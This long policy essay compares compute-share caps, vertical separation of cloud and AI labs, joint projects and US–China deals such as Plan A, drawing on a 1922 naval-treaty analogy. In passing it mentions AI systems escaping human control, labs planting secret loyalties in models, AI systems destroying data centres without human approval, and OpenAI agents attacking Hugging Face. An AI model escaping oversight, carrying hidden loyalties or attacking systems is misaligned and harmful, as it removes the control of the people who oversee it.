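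Suppose every state's share of computing power were capped at 20 per cent. The United States has 78 of every 100 units, and the rest of the world has 22. If American companies stopped buying chips, everyone else would have to grow from 22 units to 312 to bring the American share down to the cap. That would take a little over two years if the others grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total has recently. No American government would plausibly agree to such a halt. Proposals for states therefore rely on negotiated ratios among a few powers, or on limits that apply to everyone's AI systems, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

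### What holds a state to its cap

A government can enforce a cap on a company because the company is subject to its laws. The government can demand records, block a purchase or order a sale, and the company cannot opt out. No authority has that power over the United States or China. A cap on either country depends on its agreement, on other states' ability to check that it complies, and on what they can do if it doesn't.

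Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement that would use chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done. In an agreement based on verification, each state uses the chips to show that it is following the rules. If one state stops following them, the others can stop too. The threat of a more dangerous world is supposed to keep members from leaving, but any of them can leave at any time.

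In an agreement based on rulesets, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and they accept new rules only if all or most of the member states have signed them cryptographically. A government that changed its mind could not rewrite the rules alone. It would have to manufacture new chips without the special processor that enforces them, which would give the others time to react. This is much closer to how a law binds a company. However, a chip would have to determine from technical information whether a computation is dangerous, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result. A cap on the amount of compute avoids this problem. Aarne and Petrie think that tracking the chip supply would be enough to enforce a limit on total data-centre compute, without any special processors.

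A state can also limit another state without its consent if it controls something the other needs. American export controls limit China in this way, and the country allocations in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited many more countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls the rule the most comprehensive American attempt to regulate worldwide access to compute. Limits of this kind bind only the state that depends on the supply.

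Aarne and Petrie observe that no state has the full supply chain for the most advanced chips. The factories, for example, are mostly in Taiwan and depend on Dutch machines. They suggest that states could deliberately keep the supply chain divided so that no country or bloc could produce chips on its own. This would be a kind of vertical separation for countries, which already exists to some extent but may not last. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

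### Capping firms when a rival state can pool

A cap on each firm doesn't limit the national total. If a 20 per cent cap forced Google to sell a fifth of its chips, Amazon could buy them all and still be under the limit, and the American share would stay the same. Four American companies at the cap could own 80 per cent of the world's compute. A cap on a state doesn't limit concentration within the country, because a government could give the whole national allowance to one company or to a project of its own.

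Limiting companies at home conflicts with keeping up with a rival abroad. The AI Futures Project thinks the compute in a single project is what counts, so a country can gain by pooling. In its scenario, China starts in 2026 to gather two-thirds of its compute into one national project, which then holds 10 per cent of the world's total. The leading American company reaches 15 to 20 per cent without any pooling, so America's fivefold national advantage shrinks to one and a half to two times between the leading projects.

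The formula for converting compute into time gives an estimate of how much time a state could lose by adopting a domestic cap. The table assumes, as before, that compute grows fivefold a year and that software efficiency triples for everyone.

| American leader's share of world compute | Against a Chinese project with 10 per cent | Against a Chinese project with 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
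| 10 per cent | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 5 per cent | 3 months behind | Level |

The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the last column better fits the lower recent estimates of Chinese compute. A 20 per cent cap on use would not have held back the United States at the end of 2025, since no American lab used more than about 11 per cent of the world's working compute. A cap would put the United States at a disadvantage as it approached the share that China could pool, and a cap below that share would put the Chinese project ahead.

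Legislators could let the government suspend the cap in an emergency and pool the country's compute. If the United States pooled its 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China its 15 per cent, the American project would be about seven months ahead. But that project would also control a far larger share of compute than any company has held. Such a law would need a strong check on whoever could suspend the cap. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's power to regulate AI.

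Kokotajlo also thinks the United States could restrain its companies without losing much ground. He suggests requiring frontier developers to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, a split he guesses is now about even. The rule might slow American progress by 25 to 50 per cent, but he says China would catch up "only a little bit" because its labs copy ideas that American companies publish or leak, probably benefit from spying, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese labs too. He says he hasn't thought this through in detail. If he is right, this protection would last only while American companies lead. Once Chinese labs drew level, they would have to rely more on their own research, and pooled compute would matter more.

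### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper starts from many of the same facts but recommends the opposite approach to China. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier through smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation, and that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if it closed off these sources. It wants democracies to set the rules for AI because authoritarian governments could use the technology to automate repression that now needs human enforcers, and to strengthen their armies and hackers. It adds that a close race would push companies to release models with fewer precautions, and that China would negotiate more productively on safety if the United States were far ahead.

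The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the growth rates in the table, that advantage gives a lead of about 11 months if Chinese labs get every software improvement at the same time as American ones, and about 18 months if they make no software progress at all. Reaching Anthropic's target would therefore require limits on copying as well as on chips, and the upper end of its range looks optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the leading project in each country has the same share of its country's compute, so the lead would be shorter if Chinese projects pooled their compute.

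In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the few labs that lead the world are all American. Anthropic would presumably be one of them and would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. Its paper relies on elected governments to shape the rules but proposes no limit on how far those labs could pull ahead of everyone else in their own country. A two-year lead over China would also be a two-year lead over most other governments, which could make the American labs and the American government very hard to restrain. By November, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for federal limits on the most powerful models, and such limits could shorten that lead.

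Critics of this race disagree about what is wrong with it. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to escape human control if companies keep racing, whichever country wins. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* accepts the competition but argues that a policy focused on chips, cloud and models is too narrow, partly because China is building strength in lower layers of the industry. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that rivalry with China will drive AI policy as much as domestic problems will. Kokotajlo now partly agrees, and says it might be better to regulate at home first and negotiate only if China raced ahead.

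Kokotajlo and Anthropic both expect China to be more willing to make a deal if it is behind. They differ on how a lead would affect the United States. Kokotajlo thinks Americans would probably be the more reluctant side, because a country that is ahead tends to think things are going fine. He also thinks export controls have probably made a deal less likely, because smuggling has scattered chips that even the Chinese government may not be able to find. In that case, China couldn't prove it was complying even if it wanted to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

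### Proposals for parity

Aarne and Petrie's "balance of power guarantees" could limit total data-centre compute, the size of training runs, or measured capabilities. Limiting total compute would do more than limiting training runs, since it would also restrict how many AI researchers a state could run. Under a capability cap, the tests would have to work on a government that was trying to fool them, and a state with more chips could still deploy its models more widely.

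In another version, a leading state would let other states run its models on their own chips. The models would be sealed so that nobody could copy them or remove their safeguards, and the leader could not withdraw them later. Alternatively, each bloc could have the power to switch off much of the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly, but it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share.

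Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that leading states would give up a great deal. These states would rather offer narrower "sovereignty guarantees", such as a promise not to develop missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. But no one knows which new technologies might have that effect, and by the time one appeared, the weaker state would have much less bargaining power. They therefore expect states that are behind to push for parity early.

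AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, describes how the United States and China might agree on something similar. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the two governments hold back AI research that would otherwise produce superintelligence in about 2030, delaying it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent.

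Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal in three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design or manufacture them.
2. They locate existing chips, using sales records and the size and power use of large data centres. The authors think this would find 98.5 per cent.
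3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is computing.

Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. The authors calculate that if China used the missing 1.5 per cent of its chips for a secret project, it would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion.

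Both countries would then raise a common ceiling on AI capability. They would also use a market in compute permits to limit their economies to one doubling a year. Research methods would be public, so that companies in other countries could catch up. Plan A would therefore limit companies as well as states, but by removing secrets instead of capping any company's share.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which the United States starts with 80 per cent of the world's compute, China with 8 per cent and the rest of the world with 12 per cent. Under the plan, these shares become 35, 20 and 45 per cent by 2040, and the American advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one. If the United States also wanted several strong companies at home, it could cap each at 10 per cent of the world's compute, and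 it would then need at least four to use its full share.

Some critics find the technical parts of the plan more convincing than the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains how the two countries would watch each other but hardly explains how they would make decisions together. For example, they would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling on capability.

### The compute that a pause leaves behind

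Davidson's main objection is that the plan holds software back while the number of chips keeps growing. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

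A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that chips cannot speed up everything, because researchers still have to wait a week for an experiment that takes a week. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes the weaker assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a year of progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. That is much slower than in Davidson's calculation, but still too fast for governments to respond calmly.

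The speed would also make the pause less stable. If one project could reach superintelligence in secret within a week, each side would be tempted to go first in case the other did. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. The same problem would arise with any cap that fixes shares of computing power but lets the total grow while governments restrict what developers do with their chips.

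The AI Futures Project was aware of this problem, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. The project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo explains that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, so both countries need to be able to destroy whatever the other has built since the deal. The new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's with few deaths and less risk of a world war. Each country would keep its older chips in storage, in the same shares as before the deal, so a breakdown would return the world roughly to where it started.

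Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works if neither side attacks, but Plan A's deterrent works only if the injured side is prepared to attack and lose its own data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, which would cut its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, or it could join the race and keep its data centres. Davidson thinks both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the other from rebuilding quickly, and by the 2030s those would be most of the physical economy.

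He sees practical problems too. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the explosion could be over. If a third power such as Europe caught up and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting AI systems destroy data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable but a false alarm catastrophic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries about false alarms even when people make the decision. He argues that vulnerable data centres are valuable hostages, and that a government that fears losing its own may strike or seize the other side's first. Some critics also doubt that host countries would agree. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one who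 cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, though Zvi thinks they might if the economics were favourable.

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first. Governments would stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. A breakdown would then be less dangerous, and governments could add chips later if software turned out to be the riskier route. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying chips that people had come to depend on. One disadvantage is that a hidden project can steal software much more easily than data centres. Developers might also have to rely on smaller models that reason in ways people cannot read, because larger models with more readable reasoning need more chips. Davidson says he is unsure which arrangement is safer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had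 worked on the scenario, also prefers to restrict the supply of compute and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

Davidson also worries that, if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, parity would leave China in a much better position to win the race than it is in now. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but he still believes the plan reduces the danger from AI systems by more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

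### The naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also fixed the balance between rival powers by ratio. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers, limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

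The United States, which had the largest building programme at the time, began the conference by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's fear that a country in the lead won't bargain, although Congress was already reluctant to pay for the ships. Japan wanted a higher ratio but accepted the lower one, partly because the Americans and British promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

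The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the navies were soon building cruisers up to that size. Japan built twelve heavy cruisers in about ten years, and some exceeded the weight limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan about 70 per cent of the American total for these ships. Many Japanese officers found even that humiliating. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

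The battleship limits held for about 14 years, longer than Plan A would need. Like battleships, large data centres are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. For AI, the equivalent of cruisers would be whatever a treaty left out, such as chips just below the legal definition, better algorithms or fleets of military drones. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting drones and other military forces directly, but note that a state could quickly convert civilian drones to military use. Plan A would control algorithms and economic growth as well as chips, which would leave fewer gaps but give inspectors much more to check than the battleship limits did.

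The Washington treaty also fixed total tonnage, so navies could not keep adding battleships while it was in force. Plan A sets no such total for compute. And the naval ratio roughly matched the strength of the existing fleets, so no country had to let a rival catch up. A treaty that froze AI compute at its level at the end of 2025 would give American companies about 15 units for every one owned by Chinese companies, and China would probably never sign it. Plan A's ratio for 2040, 35 to 20, is close to the one Japan accepted and later rejected. Alexander thinks China would accept the plan because an enforced tie is better than losing, but for the United States that tie would mean giving up most of its lead.

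## Which tool does more to stop one actor from pulling decisively ahead?

A country's legislators could adopt vertical separation, a compute-share cap or both without waiting for a treaty. A cap on the compute each actor uses would do more than separation to stop a company from pulling decisively ahead, because the leading company may rent all its chips, and separation would not limit how many it rents. Neither tool would do much about a software breakthrough or a government that took over several companies.

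### The tools on the invented example

In the invented industry, Firm A owns 25 of the 100 units of compute and uses 10 in its own lab, and Firm B owns 30 and uses none. Lab C rents 12 units from B and 8 from A, for a total of 20, and Lab D owns and uses 5. The table shows the effect of each rule on its own, then of separation combined with a cap on use.

| Rule | What has to change | Units Lab C uses | C's compute as a multiple of the next lab's | Units C rents from a competitor |
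|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Vertical separation | A sells its lab or its cloud | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 per cent cap on ownership | A sells 10 units, B sells 15 | 20 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| 15 per cent cap on use | C gives up 5 units | 15 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 8 |
| Limit on the size of training runs | No change in shares | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Separation and 15 per cent cap on use | A sells its lab or its cloud, C gives up 5 units | 15 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 |

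If compute predicts capability fairly well, C is about three months ahead of A's lab by the earlier formula for converting compute into time. The cap on use cuts this lead to about two months if other users take the 5 units, and to zero if A's lab takes them all. C's lead over D falls from six months to five if D gets none of the units.

These gains are small, but the cap would matter much more if C kept growing. If C came to use 60 units while A's lab still used 10, C would be about eight months ahead. A 15 per cent cap would have held that lead to two months.

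### Five routes to a decisive lead

| Route | Vertical separation | 15 per cent cap on use |
|---|---|---|
| An integrated firm favours its own lab | Works, unless the lab builds its own data centres | Limits the lab's size but not other favours |
| An independent lab rents heavily | Fails, and may help the lab | Works |
| Labs merge or pool their work | Stops a cloud from buying a lab, but not two labs from merging | Works against mergers, and against pooling if the law counts partners together |
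| A lab makes a software breakthrough | Fails | Helps a little afterwards |
| A government takes over several firms | Fails | Fails unless it also binds the government |

Firm A could pull ahead fastest by ending its chip rentals and giving all 25 units to its own lab. C would drop from 20 units to 12, and A's lab would go from three months behind C to three months ahead. Separation prevents this because A could no longer own both a lab and the chips it rents out. A cap on use would still let A's lab take back 5 units. Separation also ends favours that a cap would still allow, such as lower prices or access to a competitor's orders.

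But an integrated firm has other advantages. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) lists four chokepoints that large companies can exploit: computing, training data, access to foundation models, and the channels through which products reach users. Ramzanali's bill would leave Google's search engine in the same company as the Gemini models, so Google's lab would keep its best channel to the public. The bill's exemption for private clouds would also let A's lab buy chips for its own use until it had 25 units again.

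Separation could even help a lab that rents heavily. If A sold its cloud, the new owner would have no lab to protect, and C could outbid the other customers for all 15 of the cloud's units. C would then use 27 units, and its lead over A's lab would grow from three months to more than four. An ownership cap could have a similar effect, because A and B would have to sell 25 units, and C could buy 15 of them and keep renting as many as it liked. Only a cap on use would stop C from expanding in both cases.

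Mergers need different rules depending on who merges. If C bought D, the merged lab would have 25 units, two and a half times as many as A's lab. A separation law would allow this because both companies are in the same layer. Under a 15 per cent cap on use, C would already be down to 15 units and would have to give up as many units as D brought, so it would gain D's staff and methods but no compute.

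Neither a cap on use nor separation would stop A from selling its lab and merging its cloud with B's. The merged cloud would own 55 units and supply everything C uses. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that customers may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. An ownership cap is the better tool in this case.

Rival labs also watch one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It argues that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. With fewer rivals, a lab could more easily give its models a secret loyalty to one person or group. A cap makes mergers less attractive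 but can't stop labs from combining for other reasons.

A software breakthrough can move an actor ahead without extra chips, and no rule in the first table prevents this. Suppose D finds a method that gets ten times as much out of each operation, which is one to two years of ordinary progress at the rates given earlier, and keeps it secret. D's 5 units now do the work of 50, and D goes from six months behind C to four months ahead.

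A cap would limit how many chips D could add afterwards, but it would shorten D's lead by only two months. If D grew to 30 units and C stayed at 20, D would be a year ahead. If a cap held both at 15, D would still be ten months ahead.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI might gain enough of a lead to decide alone what happened next, including whether to share power by releasing its models. How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the progress, and a cap would mainly affect the concentration.

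Governments could also act against the secrecy. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement, long before the AT&T break-up, that required the company to license all of its more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. AT&T had invented the answering machine but kept it off the market, fearing that it would hurt the telephone business.

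The same settlement barred AT&T from other industries, so it combined a form of separation with forced sharing of patents. A similar sharing order would be harder to enforce against an AI lab, because patents are public but training methods are often secret.

A ban on large training runs can't prevent a breakthrough by itself either, so the regime in *The Closing Window* would also restrict research, including work on distributed training, which splits one run among many sites. These limits would hold back every lab that obeyed them, but they would also make a secret breakthrough more valuable to a lab that broke the rules.

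A government could get further ahead than any company. If it took over Firms A and B and Labs C and D, it would hold 60 of the 100 units. A law that limits companies doesn't bind the government, and lawmakers could repeal one that did. An ownership cap helps slightly. In the example, a government would get more than half the compute by taking over A and B, whereas under a 15 per cent cap it would have to take over at least four owners. But a government that can take over two companies can probably take over four.

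Outright nationalisation seems unlikely in the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing them. The main law available, the Defense Production Act, lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers' but doesn't let it run the companies. Even so, a government that always got new chips first could soon hold a large share of a fast-growing total. A cap would have to count the government's own use to prevent this.

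Foreign governments would also react to one state gathering so much compute. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how they might respond if the United States seemed likely to get AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before they did. It treats a decisive strategic advantage as deeply uncertain, but warns that rivals might fear for their country's survival and attack first. Dividing compute among American companies would do little to reassure those governments if the US government could gather it again.

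### How each tool helps the other

A cap on use requires someone to measure how much computing power each lab uses and refuse it more chips once it reaches the limit. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could do this, since they can restrict a customer's access at any time. But the researchers would have regulators decide how much each customer may have, because a cloud company earns money from every chip it rents out and would tend to allow too much.

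Firm A has a different conflict of interest. C competes with A's lab, so A would gain from refusing C, and A would see from its meters how much compute its competitor used. Separation removes this conflict. The cloud company would still want to sell more compute, but a regulator can deal with that by setting the limit.

Separation also creates an outside record of how much computing power A's lab uses, as long as the lab rents its chips. If the lab keeps private data centres, only A knows how much they are used. A law that combines both tools should therefore require companies to report the use of large private data centres to the regulator, even if it lets companies keep them.

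Independent clouds could not apply the cap by themselves, however. Each would see only its own sales to C, 12 units at B and 8 at A's former cloud. Both figures are below 15, so neither company would know that C was over the limit. A public body would have to add up the sales and tell the clouds when to stop selling to C. The law would also need an exception to any duty to accept all customers, so that a cloud could legally refuse C.

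The cap, in turn, makes up for separation's weaknesses. It limits C regardless of who owns the clouds, and it limits A's lab if the lab tries to rebuild its computing fleet after the split.

Giving cloud providers the job of refusing customers also gives them power over labs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that such private power is most dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the provider makes decisions, and can't get those decisions effectively reviewed. Labs would still need the cloud providers and have few alternatives, but the law could require providers to explain each refusal and let labs appeal quickly.

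### More rivals, faster race

The strongest reason to doubt both tools is that they are meant to produce several developers of similar strength, which may race each other and so have less time for safety. C has a three-month lead over A's lab, so it could spend up to three months testing a model without losing first place. A cap that brought the two labs level would take that time away.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers what would end such a race. One answer is to put all development of the most powerful AI into a single global project, but the paper warns that this could make the concentration of power permanent and that "the cure might be worse than the disease".

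Forethought's replies to the worry about racing are that governments can regulate all the competitors and that competition can sometimes favour safety. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation seems the better reply, because the limits on capability research discussed earlier would slow every large developer and don't depend on what customers notice. A cap without such limits could well make things worse.

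Equal rivals may not move fastest, either. Corrigan cites a well-known economic study that found competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. When competition is intense, profits are too low to pay for much research and rivals copy new ideas quickly. It isn't clear which side of that point the AI industry is on. A leader might also use its three-month lead to get further ahead, in which case a cap would not reduce safety.

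### Capped companies as a cartel

Companies barred from outgrowing one another might find it easy to stop competing. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, makes this charge against Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier". It argues that regulation favours large companies and that a joint slowdown would let developers spend less on training without fear that a competitor would overtake them. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety.

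The article compares the plan with two American precedents. During the Great Depression, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his ideas influenced the government's National Recovery Administration. Earlier, railway companies had lobbied for laws requiring published rates so that no railway could secretly undercut the others.

The railway comparison applies to a share cap too. A regulator that published every lab's share twice a year would also tell the leading labs whether any of them was expanding.

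But a cartel usually needs to restrict total output and keep newcomers out, and a share cap does neither. Any company below the cap can grow as fast as it likes, and each chip it adds raises the number the capped companies may have. Swope's plan would have covered every firm with at least 50 employees, while a 15 per cent cap could affect six companies at most. A limit on the total number of chips made each year would be much closer to a cartel. Sastry and colleagues, who consider such a quota as a way to slow AI down, expect it to raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute.

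The danger is greatest when the cap counts only frontier developers and there are few of them. Drafters can reduce it by setting a looser cap, which such a small group needs anyway, and by publishing the shares after a delay.

The article also gives a good example of why outsiders matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, whose safeguards restrict questions about hacking, so it used GLM, an open model. If rules had driven out the makers of open models, Hugging Face would have had fewer ways to respond.

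### The power of whoever allocates compute

As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the properties that make compute easy to regulate also make it a means of control for states and companies. An agency set up to prevent concentration could therefore end up with concentrated control of its own.

How serious this is depends on what the agency does. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips and sell or lease them at a pace it chose. In one example, the reserve would fill half of each company's order and keep the other half for at least six months. They warn that such a reserve might give the member states or the officials in charge too much power.

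If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips made that year account for about 70 per cent of the total at year's end. A reserve that bought all those chips and leased them out without selling any would control a far larger share of compute than any company does today.

A regulator that only enforced a share cap would have much less power. It would never own the chips, and it could not choose who got the ones a capped company gave up. But it might still have a lot of discretion over definitions, such as which companies count as partners or which chips count as AI chips. A government could use that discretion against a company it disliked, and a large company could lobby for definitions that favour it. Legislators can limit both risks by writing the main definitions into the law and letting courts review the rest.

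Dividing control among several bodies also has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues consider chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No official could then act alone. But each party with a veto could block work all the others wanted, and might demand something in return for its approval.

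### One joint project

Another response is to build one project that several parties control, instead of trying to keep several developers in balance. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. They would share the cost of the largest data centres and carry out frontier training there, and other projects would eventually join. He compares it to the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies paid part of the cost and got some of the work. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

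Belfield ranks his partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility with other states, and resistance to misuse. He puts it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

His main argument is that allies and companies would want information and a say before they put in money, so one leader could not easily misuse the project in secret. By contrast, the American government hid the cost of the Manhattan Project from Congress and the vice president.

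These checks look weaker in the details. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, after informing or consulting its partners, and he would put the data centres on American soil under American security. A partner that objected could leave, but the chips would stay behind. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more influence than the other partners because the project would need their companies to make its next generation of chips.

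A joint project is also incompatible with a cap. In the invented industry, a project that combined A's lab, C and D would use 35 units, more than twice what a 15 per cent cap allows. Legislators would have to exempt it and rely on its internal rules instead.

Forethought doubts that rules for a single project would last. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media, but somebody could reverse these policies. A company with rivals has to sell its best models to keep its customers, whatever the current policy is.

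Merging Western labs might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own labs and try harder to steal the West's results. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain.

Supporters and critics of centralisation both acknowledge the other side's arguments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leans towards a single project run by many countries, but lists bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power among its main concerns. *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the case against a single project, but concedes that many developers could find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

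Legislators could also apply vertical separation to the joint project. The project would carry out the largest pre-training runs, the main phase in building a model, and the law would bar it from every other business. Private companies would get the models on equal terms, finish training them and compete to sell them. This would keep the project from charging monopoly prices or using its profits to influence politics. But its staff would still have the most capable models before anyone else, so the countries in charge would need a way to stop the staff from using them.

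## Which tool is easier to enforce?

Vertical separation would be easier to enforce than a cap on compute use, though it would probably take longer to bring about. A regulator can look up who owns a company, and ownership rarely changes from month to month. A chip's users can change within the hour, and the chip may be in another country. A cap on chip ownership falls in between, because chips are easy to count as they leave the factory but harder to track afterwards.

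The table compares the rules on four tests. The times for the two caps are guesses, since no government has tried either. They start from the one year that a pending American bill allows for a simpler chip-tracking rule.

| Test | Vertical separation | Cap on ownership | Cap on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a regulator must observe | Shareholdings, board seats and contracts | Each large owner's chips and the world total | Who runs work on which chips, and the world total |
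| How often | Closely during the break-up, then when stakes or contracts change | About twice a year | Continuously |
| Who has authority in late 2026 | Courts, after the government proves an antitrust violation | Nobody | Nobody |
| How long it takes | One year under Ramzanali's bill, about ten through the courts | One or two years after a law passes | One or two years for rented chips, longer for private data centres |

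### Finding out who controls whom

Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed American company's voting shares has to disclose it, so a regulator can check the simplest cases from public records. The rule doesn't cover private contracts or non-voting stakes, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to legally compel companies to hand over documents to learn what was in three such contracts. In January 2024 it began studying the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion by the FTC's count. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had gained shares of the developers' equity and revenue, along with what the FTC called consultation, control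 and exclusivity rights. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took about 15 months to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and the two companies changed their agreement during the inquiry. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had a good deal of influence but not control, so it could not review the partnership as a merger. A separation law could make such decisions much easier by requiring cloud companies and AI developers to file their contracts with a regulator and making any term they left out unenforceable.

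A break-up also requires continuing supervision. After the AT&T settlement, federal judge Harold Greene supervised the ban on the local phone companies entering other businesses until Congress replaced it in 1996. The companies kept asking him for exceptions, and in 1991 he let them sell information services because an appeals court had told him to reconsider. Companies subject to an AI separation law would make similar requests as the line between a cloud platform and a model moved.

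### How long a break-up takes

| Case | Government sued | Court found a violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | Never, because the parties settled in January 1982 | Break-up complete in January 1984 |
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024 | No break-up (September 2025), both sides appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025 | No break-up (September 2026), Google plans to appeal |

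The advertising case is the closest recent test of separating layers. Google runs the software that websites use to manage their advertising space, and it also runs AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, but she refused to order the sale.

National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* summarises the judge's reasons for not ordering Google to sell AdX. Under an earlier ruling in the Microsoft case, the government must show a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court will break up a company. Google had also grown by lawful means, including purchases that regulators had approved. The government never found a suitable buyer. AdX is built into Google systems with more than 100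 million lines of code, and moving software of that size has taken other companies five to eight years, while rules on Google's conduct could be fully in place within 15 months.

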